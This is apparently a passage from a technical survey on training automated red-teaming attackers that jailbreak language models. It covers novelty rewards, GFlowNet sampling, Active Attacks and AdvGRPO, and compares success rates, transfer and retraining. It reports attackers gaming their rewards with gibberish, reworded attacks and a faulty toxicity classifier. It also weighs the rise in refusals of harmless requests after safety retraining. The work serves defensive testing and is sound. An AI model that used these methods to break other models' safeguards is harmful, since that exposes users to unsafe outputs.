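All the methods were trained against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. GBRT uses the target model's gradients, and CALM is a later curiosity method.

| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
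|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GBRT | 0.403 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| CALM | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

ToxiPrompt leads mostly in variety of wording, which is the easiest kind of variety to get by paraphrasing. Varied human-written starting points may also have helped. ToxiPrompt is only slightly ahead of CALM on toxicity.

The difference is bigger in human ratings. Three people rated the harmfulness of 20 replies per method, and ToxiPrompt averaged 0.85 to CALM's 0.52. But those replies came from each method's 30 most harmful, so the ratings compare the best attacks, not typical ones. ToxiPrompt also kept more of its toxicity than CALM when both were used against Qwen and Mistral without retraining. The comparison didn't include DiveR-CT.

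### Novelty only after success

Simply adding a novelty reward to the success reward also rewards unusual attacks that fail. Song and colleagues prevent this by giving the novelty reward only to attacks that reach a set score. Their attacker writes a series of messages for a given goal, and a judge bases the score on how fully the target's final reply serves that goal.

Attacks that pass the gate can earn two kinds of novelty reward. The coarse reward uses a fixed list of named strategies. A judge marks which strategies each message uses, and an attack earns more if few other attacks in its group use them. If an attack uses only one strategy, its reward is −log p, where p is that strategy's share of the group's eligible attacks. The reward is 0.22 for a share of 80% and 2.3 for a share of 10%.

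The fine reward discourages the attacker from reusing the same persona, framing or format within a strategy. It removes the goal from the attacks' embeddings, then measures how far each attack is from the closest other attack in its group and from the nearest attacks earlier in training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the standard deviation is given a minimum value to avoid magnifying tiny differences.

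The attacker was trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. On a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded within ten tries on 98.8%, with 2.1 times the diversity of the baseline closest to it in success rate. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded within ten tries on 71.0%, compared with 11.0% for the most diverse earlier method. Allowing ten tries makes a large difference, since a first-try success rate of about 12% would be enough to reach 71% if all the requests were equally vulnerable.

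The diversity score somewhat favours the method because, like the training reward, it removes the goal from the embeddings. A count of strategies is more independent evidence. Song and colleagues counted them using a different list from the one in training, and found that the method produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest baseline across three advanced targets. This is the strongest result among the methods here, although nobody has compared the method with DiveR-CT or ToxiPrompt on the same task.

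### What each method counts as new

| Method | An attack is new if it differs from | In terms of |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | All earlier attacks in training | Wording and meaning |
| DiveR-CT | The 16 most similar earlier attacks for meaning, all of them for wording | Wording and meaning |
| OpenAI's multi-step attacker | Its own earlier attempts at the same goal | Meaning, or style with the goal removed |
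| ToxiPrompt | The other attacks in its batch | Wording and meaning |
| CoFiBreak | The other attacks in its group, and the nearest earlier ones | Named strategies, and content with the goal removed |

Under each definition, an attacker can earn the reward without finding anything new. ToxiPrompt's batches contain eight prompts by default, so the attacker can write the same eight kinds of attack in every batch. OpenAI's attacker could learn five styles and reuse them for every goal. Curiosity and DiveR-CT store earlier attacks but don't separate subject from style, so an attacker can apply one trick to one subject after another. CoFiBreak's comparison with earlier attacks is meant to prevent this, but its coarse reward covers only the strategies on its list.

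The most general way to exploit a novelty reward is to reword an old attack. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the prompt-injection attackers it studied satisfied their diversity terms by varying the wording of a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing during training. Its method keeps a dictionary of the strategies the attacker has already used and rewards attacks that use other strategies. The dictionary has to be updated during training, because a fixed one would keep rewarding the same discovery.

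DiveR-CT is a better starting point than the original curiosity reward for a tester with no particular failure in mind, because it forgets less and its success rate is easier to control. A tester with a list of goals needs a judge for each goal and a novelty measure that doesn't depend on the attack's subject. Both testers would benefit from evaluating the attacks with a diversity measure that wasn't part of the reward.

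## Sampling attacks in proportion to reward, and retraining the target

Novelty rewards encourage variety that the original objective doesn't reward. Another option is to change the objective so that the attacker learns to write each text with probability proportional to its reward. An attack with half the reward of another should then appear half as often, and no successful attack should disappear. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) learn to sample this way. An early use was to propose molecules that might bind to a protein, since chemists want many promising candidates, not only the top-scoring one.

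### The trajectory-balance loss

Let R(y) be a positive reward for the text y, and let Z be the sum of R over all possible texts. The generator should write y with probability R(y)/Z. Nobody can compute Z, so the method learns an estimate of it, Z′, along with the generator. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, minimise this loss for each text:

L(y) = ( log Z′ + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

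The square is zero only if Z′ · π(y) = R(y). If this holds for every text, we can sum both sides over all texts. The probabilities sum to one, so the left side adds up to Z′ and the right side to Z. Therefore Z′ = Z and π(y) = R(y)/Z, which is the distribution we wanted. Conversely, these values make the loss zero for every text.

The gradient shows how this differs from maximising reward:

∇L = 2 · log( Z′ · π(y) / R(y) ) · ∇ log π(y)

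Training the generator to sample in proportion to reward lowers the probability of any text it writes more often than that proportion, even if the text's reward is high. A policy gradient, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of every text that scores above the baseline, however common it already is.

In the earlier example with three texts, B and C are equally good and the reference model writes B twice as often. At β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.54 and 0.27, which can serve as R. Suppose the generator now writes B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each, and Z′ is 0.54. The loss is then almost zero for B and about 15 for C, so a single sample of C produces a large update towards writing it more often. GRPO would give B and C the same advantage because they are equally good.

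Training has to include C for this to work. If the generator always wrote B, the loss could be zero on everything it sampled. Whitammer and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for training texts from a source that could produce any text. As with soft Q-learning, training can reuse stored samples or draw more random ones.

These extra samples probably account for most of the benefit. If R(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the target distribution is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty. On the generator's own samples, the average update also points in the same direction as it would under that penalty, because log Z′ acts as a baseline and averages out. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) argues that training only on fresh samples can leave a generator stuck, and that a store of older samples helps it keep exploring.

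The method is also closely related to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes soft Q-learning. Setting R(y) = exp(r(y)/α), where α is the weight of the entropy bonus, gives the same distribution. For text, the trajectory-balance loss is the path-consistency equation from soft Q-learning, applied at the first token, with log Z as the value of the empty text.

This equivalence requires that only one sequence of tokens produces each text. But a molecule can be assembled in many orders. If one molecule has ten orders and another has only one, simple entropy regularisation would build the first ten times as often for the same reward. GFlowNet training corrects for this. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) limited the equivalence to cases with a single route to each object, while *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) argued for a deeper connection.

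*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) reports that using a learned estimate, Z′, often makes gradients noisy and training unstable. It proposes a contrastive loss instead, which compares two texts so that Z, which is the same for both, cancels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate log Z without learning it, by averaging log R(y) − log π(y) over a batch. At the optimum, every term in that average equals log Z.

### A two-stage attacker

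Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used this loss to train a GPT-2 attacker with 124 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful requests from existing collections, so the method doesn't start entirely without examples. The reward for an attack x was

R(x) = exp( (1/β) · average of log p ) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

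where p is the judge's probability that a reply is toxic, the average covers five replies, β = 0.1 and γ = 1. The first factor is the geometric mean of the five scores, raised to the tenth power. An attack whose replies all score 0.9 therefore gets about 360 times the weight of one whose replies all score 0.5. The geometric mean also favours reliable attacks. If four replies score 0.9 and one scores 0.001, it is only 0.23.

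Training has two stages:

1. Train the attacker with the trajectory-balance loss for 5,000 steps. Draw each attack either from the current attacker, at varying temperatures, or from a store of earlier attacks. Keep every new attack whose toxicity score and probability under the reference model are high enough.
2. Go back to the starting model and train it by maximum likelihood on the attacks that were kept.

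Attacks on Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, succeeded 11.6% of the time after the first stage and 85.2% after the second. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of choosing β and γ. A small β produced effective but similar attacks, and a large β produced varied attacks that failed. Results depended much less on β after the second stage.

The first stage also seems to have fallen well short of its target distribution. At β = 0.1, an attack scoring 0.9 has 3.5 billion times the weight of one scoring 0.1, so an attacker that sampled in proportion to R should rarely fail. The search in this stage found good attacks, but the attacker didn't generate them often enough. Maximum likelihood is a far easier way to learn them, and it weights all stored attacks equally, whether they scored 0.75 or 0.99.

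### Transfer to other models

Lee and colleagues then tried the attacks developed against Gemma-2b-it on ten other models, without further training. The table gives success rates.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Lowest of the other ten | Highest of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with five examples | 18.3% | 7.7% | 27.3% |
| Supervised, on existing requests | 3.9% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Plain policy gradient | 98.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
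| PPO with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 22.9% | 77.2% |

Plain policy gradient had the highest success rate against the model it was trained against, but its attacks worked on only one other model, Mistral-7B. It wrote almost the same prompt every time, so its transfer results mostly show whether that prompt works on each model. The two-stage attacks worked on all ten models, though less often on the Llama 2 models than on other versions of Gemma. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks developed against Llama-2-7b-chat also succeeded against GPT-4o.

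A tester can also use the stored attacks to adapt to a new target by scoring them again on the new target's replies, keeping the ones that work and repeating only the second stage. Lee and colleagues did this for five models and got a much higher success rate than with direct transfer.

Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the training times were:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 5 days 7 hours |
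| PPO with a novelty reward | 4 days 7 hours |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 1 day 18 hours |
| GFlowNet, second stage | 2 hours more |

Bartoldson and colleagues sped up the first stage by using several GPUs to search for attacks while another trains the attacker. Training a Llama attacker with 1 billion parameters took 5.7 hours instead of 37.4, with similar success and diversity. That run used eight GPUs instead of one, so total GPU time rose from about 37 hours to 46. With GPT-2 models, four GPUs cut the time from 11.9 hours to 1.7, but diversity fell from 0.65 to 0.42.

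None of these methods protects against an inaccurate classifier. Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier to train attackers against Llama-2-7b-chat, but it gave plain refusals scores of around 0.9. The GFlowNet, policy-gradient and novelty attackers all learned to exploit this. Switching to Llama Guard, which evaluates the request and reply together, reduced the problem.

### Why the novelty reward scored zero

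A success rate of 0% is surprising for a method that worked well in the original curiosity experiments, although those mostly attacked models with little safety training. Lee and colleagues' version of the method also found effective attacks against GPT-2 and Dolly, and some against Llama-3.1-8B. It failed completely only against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat.

They attribute this to the attacker concentrating on diversity when successes were rare. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation. The novelty attacker's prompts had an average cosine distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the two-stage attacker's, but none was good enough to store. DiveR-CT's adjustable multiplier addresses this weakness of fixed reward weights.

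Rare successes can't fully explain the Gemma results. The supervised attacker, from which the reinforcement-learned attackers started, already succeeded 4% of the time according to one of the paper's tables and 15% according to another. Plain policy gradient raised this to 98%. The novelty attacker must have stopped writing some successful attacks that its starting model could write, so its reward terms were probably poorly balanced for this target.

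*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because its team overlaps with Lee's and used a similar setup. Its attacker was about twelve times larger than Lee's, and the novelty reward was based only on meaning. The attacker succeeded over 99.9% of the time against Mistral-7B and 93% against Llama-3.2-3B. Against a Qwen and a newer Gemma model, it averaged about 67%, with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. Two nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures.

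The method therefore seems more unreliable than ineffective. Lee and colleagues report averages over five runs, but in several cases the results vary so little between runs that the runs may have been five sets of prompts from one trained attacker. If so, the 0% could come from a single unlucky training run.

### Retraining the target on the attacks

Variety in the attacks matters to a developer if it helps fix the target. A direct test is to train the target to refuse one attacker's prompts and then see whether it also resists prompts from other attackers.

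Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of their six attackers. They told Gemma-2b-it to refuse each prompt, and trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's set of refusals. Then they tested every copy against every attacker. The prompts from plain policy gradient and from the novelty attacker failed against all the retrained copies, so those results don't show which copies resist attacks better. The table shows how often the GFlowNet attacks succeeded.

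| Target retrained on attacks from | First-stage attacks | Two-stage attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Supervised attacker | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| Prompting with examples | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| Plain policy gradient | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Only the two-stage prompts produced a robust model. Attacks written by prompting with examples succeeded against that model 1.7% of the time, compared with 15% or more for most of the other copies. The novelty row matches the untouched model to two decimal places, so it may not be a separate measurement.

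The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the sets also differed in how many of their prompts worked. At the success rates above, the 1,024 two-stage prompts contained about 870 successful attacks, and the first-stage prompts only about 120. But plain policy gradient produced about 1,000 successful attacks with almost no variety, and training on those didn't help either. Most likely, a training set needs both a large number of successful attacks and variety among them.

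### Making the attacker move on

Sampling in proportion to reward doesn't guarantee that an attacker finds the harder attacks. Yun and colleagues observed that a GFlowNet attacker's prompts could look varied by cosine distance even though nearly all were about one subject, such as finding out where somebody lives. To fix this, they retrain the target during the attack so that old attacks stop earning a reward.

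The attacker trains for 5,000 steps. After every 1,000, the method does three things:

1. It trains the target to refuse the successful attacks found so far.
2. It resets the attacker to its starting point.
3. It empties the store of attacks used to train the attacker, but keeps all the successful ones in a separate collection.

At the end, a final attacker learns from the whole collection by maximum likelihood, as in Lee's second stage.

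Suppose easy attacks score 0.9 and hard ones 0.5, and the reference model writes both equally often. With the reward that Yun and colleagues use and β = 0.1, the optimal attacker writes e⁴ ≈ 55 easy attacks for every hard one. If retraining the target lowers the easy attacks' score to 0.05, the optimal attacker instead writes e^4.5 ≈ 90 hard attacks for every easy one. Resetting the attacker also matters, because one that had already specialised in easy attacks might never write a hard one.

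They tested this on four models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The figures below are success rates averaged over all four models, calculated from the paper's defence rates.

| Target retrained on attacks from | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Prompting with examples | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| Plain policy gradient | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 39.2% | 48.5% |
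| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Active Attacks were slightly less successful than GFlowNet attacks against untouched targets, but much harder to defend against. A developer who looked only at the first row would have chosen the GFlowNet attacks, which were the worse training examples.

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Active Attacks* describes an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times. These numbers come from different match-ups on one Qwen model. Active Attacks succeeds 31.28% of the time against a target retrained on GFlowNet attacks, and GFlowNet attacks succeed 0.07% of the time against a target retrained on Active Attacks. Because the second rate is close to zero, the ratio is huge and can change a lot with a few prompts. On the four-model averages, it is about 117. The drop from 28.1% to 0.4% in the last column is more relevant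 to a developer.

Yun and colleagues also used attack prompts found against the smallest Qwen model to retrain nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. These models then resisted 97.5% to 99.4% of the test attacks, compared with 56% to 99.7% after retraining on GFlowNet prompts. Both ranges overstate the models' resistance, because two of the six attackers in the test rarely succeeded even against models that had not been retrained.

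Retraining the target added only 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes. Variety levelled off after about five rounds. The procedure also improved attackers trained with plain policy gradient or the novelty reward, so it doesn't depend on GFlowNets.

### Training attacker and target together

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), alternates more quickly. It uses GRPO to train the attacker for 10 steps, then the target for 10, for up to 500 steps in total. The attacker gets some separate training first, because otherwise the target wins too easily, since resisting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones.

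GPT-4.1 scores each reply to an attack for how well it matches the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), each from 0 to 10. The attack reward is

A = a · (c + d) / 200

The attacker also earns a reward for writing coherent prompts that stay on the assigned goal. The target earns 1 − A on attacks. Half of its training requests are harmless, and on those it earns a reward for relevant, detailed answers, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. The formula gives A = 0.5 even when the reply to an attack is harmless, if it is fully relevant and detailed, so the target earns more from a short refusal than from a careful safe answer.

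The best attacker, trained only against GPT-4.1, succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests within five messages, compared with about 60% for the same model without that training. The trained attacker also succeeded 82–93% of the time against three models that it hadn't trained against. Removing a model's refusals wasn't enough to make it a good attacker, as one such Llama model succeeded only about 14% of the time.

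The target in the joint training was Qwen2.5-7B. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared joint training with two earlier methods: Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and target, and AdvGame, which trains two models on preferences between outputs. The first four columns of results give attack success rates on standard test sets, and the last two give the share of harmless requests refused, all of which resemble harmful ones.

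| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Refused, XSTest | Refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

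These test sets existed before training, so they measure robustness to unseen attacks better than another attacker built by the same team would. AdvGRPO made the target much safer, but attacks from WildJailbreak and from DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that circulated online, still succeeded far more often against it than against the target trained with AdvGame.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that narrow attacks may explain the weakness on DAN. Their attacker nearly always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Tava found a similar loss of variety when training an attacker and a defender together. To increase variety, Bullwinkel and colleagues added an entropy bonus on the first few tokens, where an attack's strategy usually becomes clear. Average cosine distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and success fell from 84% to 73%. The attacker now wrote about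 documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but it still hid the request in a harmless-looking scenario. A second method kept token entropy stable but did not change the attacks.

The explanation is plausible but untested. AdvGame differs from AdvGRPO in its algorithm as well as in its attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't train a target against a more varied version of their own attacker. They did test other parts of the method by removing them one at a time. Without the attacker's initial training, average success on WildJailbreak rose from 22% to 32%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 17 points.

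### The cost of refusing too much

A target can resist every attack by refusing every request, so a low attack success rate means little without testing whether the target also refuses harmless requests. One such test isn't enough. In the table, AdvGame's target refused the most on XSTest, but the AdvGRPO target trained against the larger attacker refused the most on WildJailbreak's harmless requests. It refused 11.2% of them, compared with 0.8% for the original model. This is a large increase, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe compliance on these requests as high.

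Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm the attacks could do. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 10 are attacks and 200 are harmless but look suspicious. Based on the WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak figures, training against the larger attacker would prevent about two harmful replies and cause about 21 unnecessary refusals. Preventing those replies would justify the refusals if the attacks sought help with a weapon, but not if they sought insults.

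Lee and Yun's teams didn't measure how often their retrained targets refused harmless requests. They trained the targets only on refusals and checked for side effects with general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores barely changed, and Yun's retrained model improved slightly on school mathematics, so it wasn't refusing everything. But these tests contain few requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones.

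The successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print in *Active Attacks* include a question about how doctors treat tetanus and another about a US senator's phone number. The judge flagged the first reply as specialised advice and the second as a breach of privacy. A target that learns to refuse such questions will score better against the attacker but become less useful to ordinary users. Two sensible precautions are adding harmless requests to the training data, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and having a person remove harmless questions from the collected attacks.

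AI companies have begun to use trained attackers on their own products. OpenAI's GPT-Red is one example, but the very low failure rate OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only GPT-Red's attacks. Such a rate can miss many failures on other attacks. In Yun's results, targets retrained on GFlowNet attacks failed on only 2% of new GFlowNet attacks but on 28% of those from Active Attacks. To check whether retraining has worked, a developer needs attacks from a source that wasn't used in it. People are one such source, and Tava cites lessons from red-teaming more than 100 products that emphasise the importance of human judgement.

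## Keeping the generated text fluent

An attacker can earn rewards for success and novelty with text that no person would write. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, the judge assigned gibberish a toxicity score of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. An attack needs a score above 0.5 to count as successful, but gibberish can still score higher than a fluent request that the target refuses. Two attackers trained without a fluency term converged on gibberish and produced no successful attacks.

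### Who will read the text

A summary or a simplified news article is useless if people can't read it. Test inputs need to be natural because a developer wants to know what will happen when ordinary people use the product. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* argues that short, simple attacks are more valuable to find because real people are more likely to discover them. Lee and colleagues point out that unnatural attacks are also easy to stop, because a simple filter can reject text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Unnatural attacks still matter if the developer has no such filter, since an attacker can paste in gibberish.

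A prompt that only a machine will read doesn't need to be fluent. When Guo and colleagues trained prompts to steer a model towards a topic, they rewarded the fluency of the model's sentences but not of the prompts. Requiring readable prompts can make them less effective. In *RLPrompt*'s (2022) experiments on changing the style of Yelp reviews, a fluency constraint lowered the prompts' perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving a review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), a fluency penalty removed strange tokens but made the optimised prompts poorer substitutes for the originals. However, *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports much lower perplexity with comparable accuracy.

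### Likelihood and length

Most fluency measures start from a text's log-likelihood under a language model, log p(y), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its T tokens. Perplexity turns the average per token into a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity(y) = exp( −log p(y) / T )

If every token has a log-probability of −2, the perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4 at any length, but the total log-likelihood is −40 for 20 tokens and −80 for 40. A reward based on the total therefore gives the longer text a much lower score, even though both texts are equally natural.

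Using the average log-probability per token fixes this but encourages repetition, as it does with confidence rewards. Suppose a text has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −4 each, for a perplexity of 55. If the generator adds 20 tokens that repeat an earlier phrase, at −0.5 each, the text gets worse but its score improves, because the average rises to −2.25 and the perplexity falls to 9.5.

Lee and colleagues give three example attacks with nearly equal attack rewards but very different likelihoods. The last column shows the log-likelihood divided by the number of words.

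| Text | Words | Log of attack reward | Log-likelihood | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −0.06 | −83.09 | −4.9 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.01 | −87.53 | −5.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.04 | −25.96 | −2.6 |

Their full reward multiplies the attack reward by the likelihood, so it strongly favours the third text. With their settings, that text would still earn a higher reward than the first even if the judge's score for it fell to 0.004.

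Length accounts for only about 30% of the gap. The rest comes from unusual wording and unusual subject matter, and likelihood doesn't separate the two. Lee and colleagues describe the first two texts as grammatically valid. The texts are also a little clumsy, so part of their low likelihood is justified, but a well-written sentence on a rare subject would also lose reward.

### What the KL penalty adds

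The KL penalty also uses the reference model's likelihood, but combines it with the generator's entropy, H(π):

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · E[log π_ref(y)] + β · H(π)

A reward for likelihood alone is highest when the generator always writes the same short, bland text. The entropy term prevents this. A generator that writes exactly like the reference model receives no penalty, however long its texts are.

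The penalty discourages text that the reference model would almost never write, but it also ties the generator to the reference model's subjects and style as well as its grammar. At small weights, it does little for fluency. Hong and colleagues used β = 0.001. At that weight, a generator that always writes the same text, with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the reference model, receives a penalty of only 0.14, while the reward for a successful attack can be as high as 1.

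### A threshold in place of a reward

A test input only has to be natural enough, so a threshold can replace the fluency reward. In their second stage, Lee and colleagues keep only attacks with a log-likelihood above −100. All three texts in the table pass, and the attacker then learns from them equally. But whether a text passes still depends on its length. If its log-likelihood averages −2 per token, any text longer than 50 tokens fails.

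*Stable-GFlowNet* instead averages the log-probabilities of only the k least likely tokens, and gives no reward if that average is below a threshold. Its main experiments use k = 7, and a threshold of about −10 gave a good balance between success and variety. Three examples show how this works:

- A text has 33 ordinary tokens at −1 and seven nonsensical ones at −12. Its perplexity is about 19, which looks normal, but the seven worst tokens average −12, so it fails.
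- A text has 100 tokens at −2 each. Its log-likelihood is −200, but the seven worst tokens average −2, so it passes.
- A text contains one rare name at −15, and its next six least likely tokens are at −3. The average is −4.7, so it passes. With k = 1, the name alone would make it fail.

The researchers compared four ways of handling fluency, using small Qwen models as attacker and target. The table shows how many distinct successful attacks they found among 1,024 attempts, after grouping similar ones. The two columns give results for the trajectory-balance loss and the paper's contrastive version of it.

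| Fluency term | Trajectory balance | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on total log-likelihood | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the likelihood reward with a threshold. The choice of threshold made almost no difference with the ordinary loss but mattered more with the contrastive loss. The two attackers in the last row produced varied text and still succeeded 86% and 83% of the time. The comparison doesn't measure fluency, so a looser constraint may have done better partly by allowing stranger text.

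When the threshold was too loose, at −20 or below, the attacker again found no successful attacks. Even a well-chosen threshold gives no extra reward for fluency above the minimum, so training may push the generator's text towards that minimum.

### Rules and classifiers

Simpler tools each prevent a particular kind of bad text:

- A repetition penalty stops loops. These are a common failure: without a gibberish penalty, the attacker in *David vs. Goliath* (2026) often filled its entire 1,024-token limit, mostly by repeating itself. But some repetition is legitimate. The Summary Loop's check for repeated three-word sequences would penalise a summary for naming "the European Union" twice.
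- A length penalty stops padding, but also discourages attacks that need a long set-up. OpenAI's researchers don't penalise attacks below a minimum length, and penalise all those above a maximum equally. Once an attack has passed the maximum, further padding costs nothing.
- A format rule, such as requiring a question mark, is cheap and easy to check. Gibberish that ends in a question mark passes too.

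A fluency classifier can catch a wider range of problems. In their instruction experiments, Hong and colleagues subtracted from the reward a public classifier's estimate of the probability that an attack was gibberish. A completely nonsensical attack lost one point, as much as the most toxic reply could add. All the attackers trained with reinforcement learning reduced the average penalty to 0.1 or less.

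The curious attacker still got past the classifier by writing incomplete sentences. Dolly, one of the targets, tended to continue such sentences instead of treating them as instructions, and some of the continuations were toxic. The classifier can also reject realistic inputs, because it counts sentences with grammatical errors as mild gibberish and many real users make such errors.

### Why success, variety and fluency conflict

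An entropy bonus encourages variety, but it is highest when tokens are chosen uniformly at random. For a 20-token attack, a generator that picks each token this way from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of 20 · ln 50,000 ≈ 216. A generator that picks from about 20 plausible tokens at each step has an entropy of 20 · ln 20 ≈ 60. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the difference adds 1.6 points to the random generator's reward, which is more than the full reward for success, and with a weight of 1 it adds 156.

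Hong and colleagues found similar success rates at every weight they tried below 1, and a considerably lower rate at 1. Their attackers evidently didn't exploit the bonus fully at 0.01, perhaps because training ended too soon. The calculation still shows why a weight that looks small can be risky, particularly in a longer run.

A strong KL penalty has the opposite effect, protecting fluency at the cost of success.

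Filler text raises measured diversity without adding anything useful. Suppose two identical attacks have the embedding (1, 0, 0), so the cosine distance between them is 0. The attacker adds a different irrelevant sentence to each, and the embeddings become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The distance is now 0.5, although the attacks still use the same trick.

Neither perplexity nor a gibberish classifier will penalise the added sentences if they are well written. Total log-likelihood will, because every extra token lowers it. This bias against long texts is usually a fault, but it is useful here.

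### Setting the weights

No set of weights suits every task, but a developer can find reasonable ones in a fixed order:

1. Choose the fluency threshold before training. Score a few hundred ordinary texts of the right kind, including some with rare names, slang and imperfect grammar, and some deliberate nonsense. Set the threshold so that nearly all the ordinary texts pass and nearly all the nonsense fails. The ordinary texts don't have to be answers to the task, so this needs no labelled data.
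2. Train with only the success reward, the threshold and a small KL penalty. If the text becomes strange, tighten the threshold before raising β, because a higher β also restricts what the text can be about. If the text is fluent but success doesn't rise, try lowering β.
3. Rescale any diversity rewards to cover about the same range as the success reward. Hong and colleagues found that a weight of 1 worked best for both of their novelty rewards, probably because all three rewards had similar ranges.
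4. Add one diversity reward at a time, starting at about a tenth of the weight on success, and repeat each setting with at least three random seeds. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a diversity reward sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed.
5. Try an entropy bonus last. Start with a very small weight and stop increasing it when success or fluency falls.
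6. For each setting, measure success, diversity among the successful texts, and perplexity under a language model that played no part in the reward. Read about 50 texts as well, because perplexity won't reveal fluent filler. Reject any setting whose text isn't natural enough, then choose among the rest by success and diversity.

Changing the target may require new weights. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but acknowledge that the best weight for novelty can depend on the model and the task. They suggest adjusting it automatically during training so that success takes priority over novelty.
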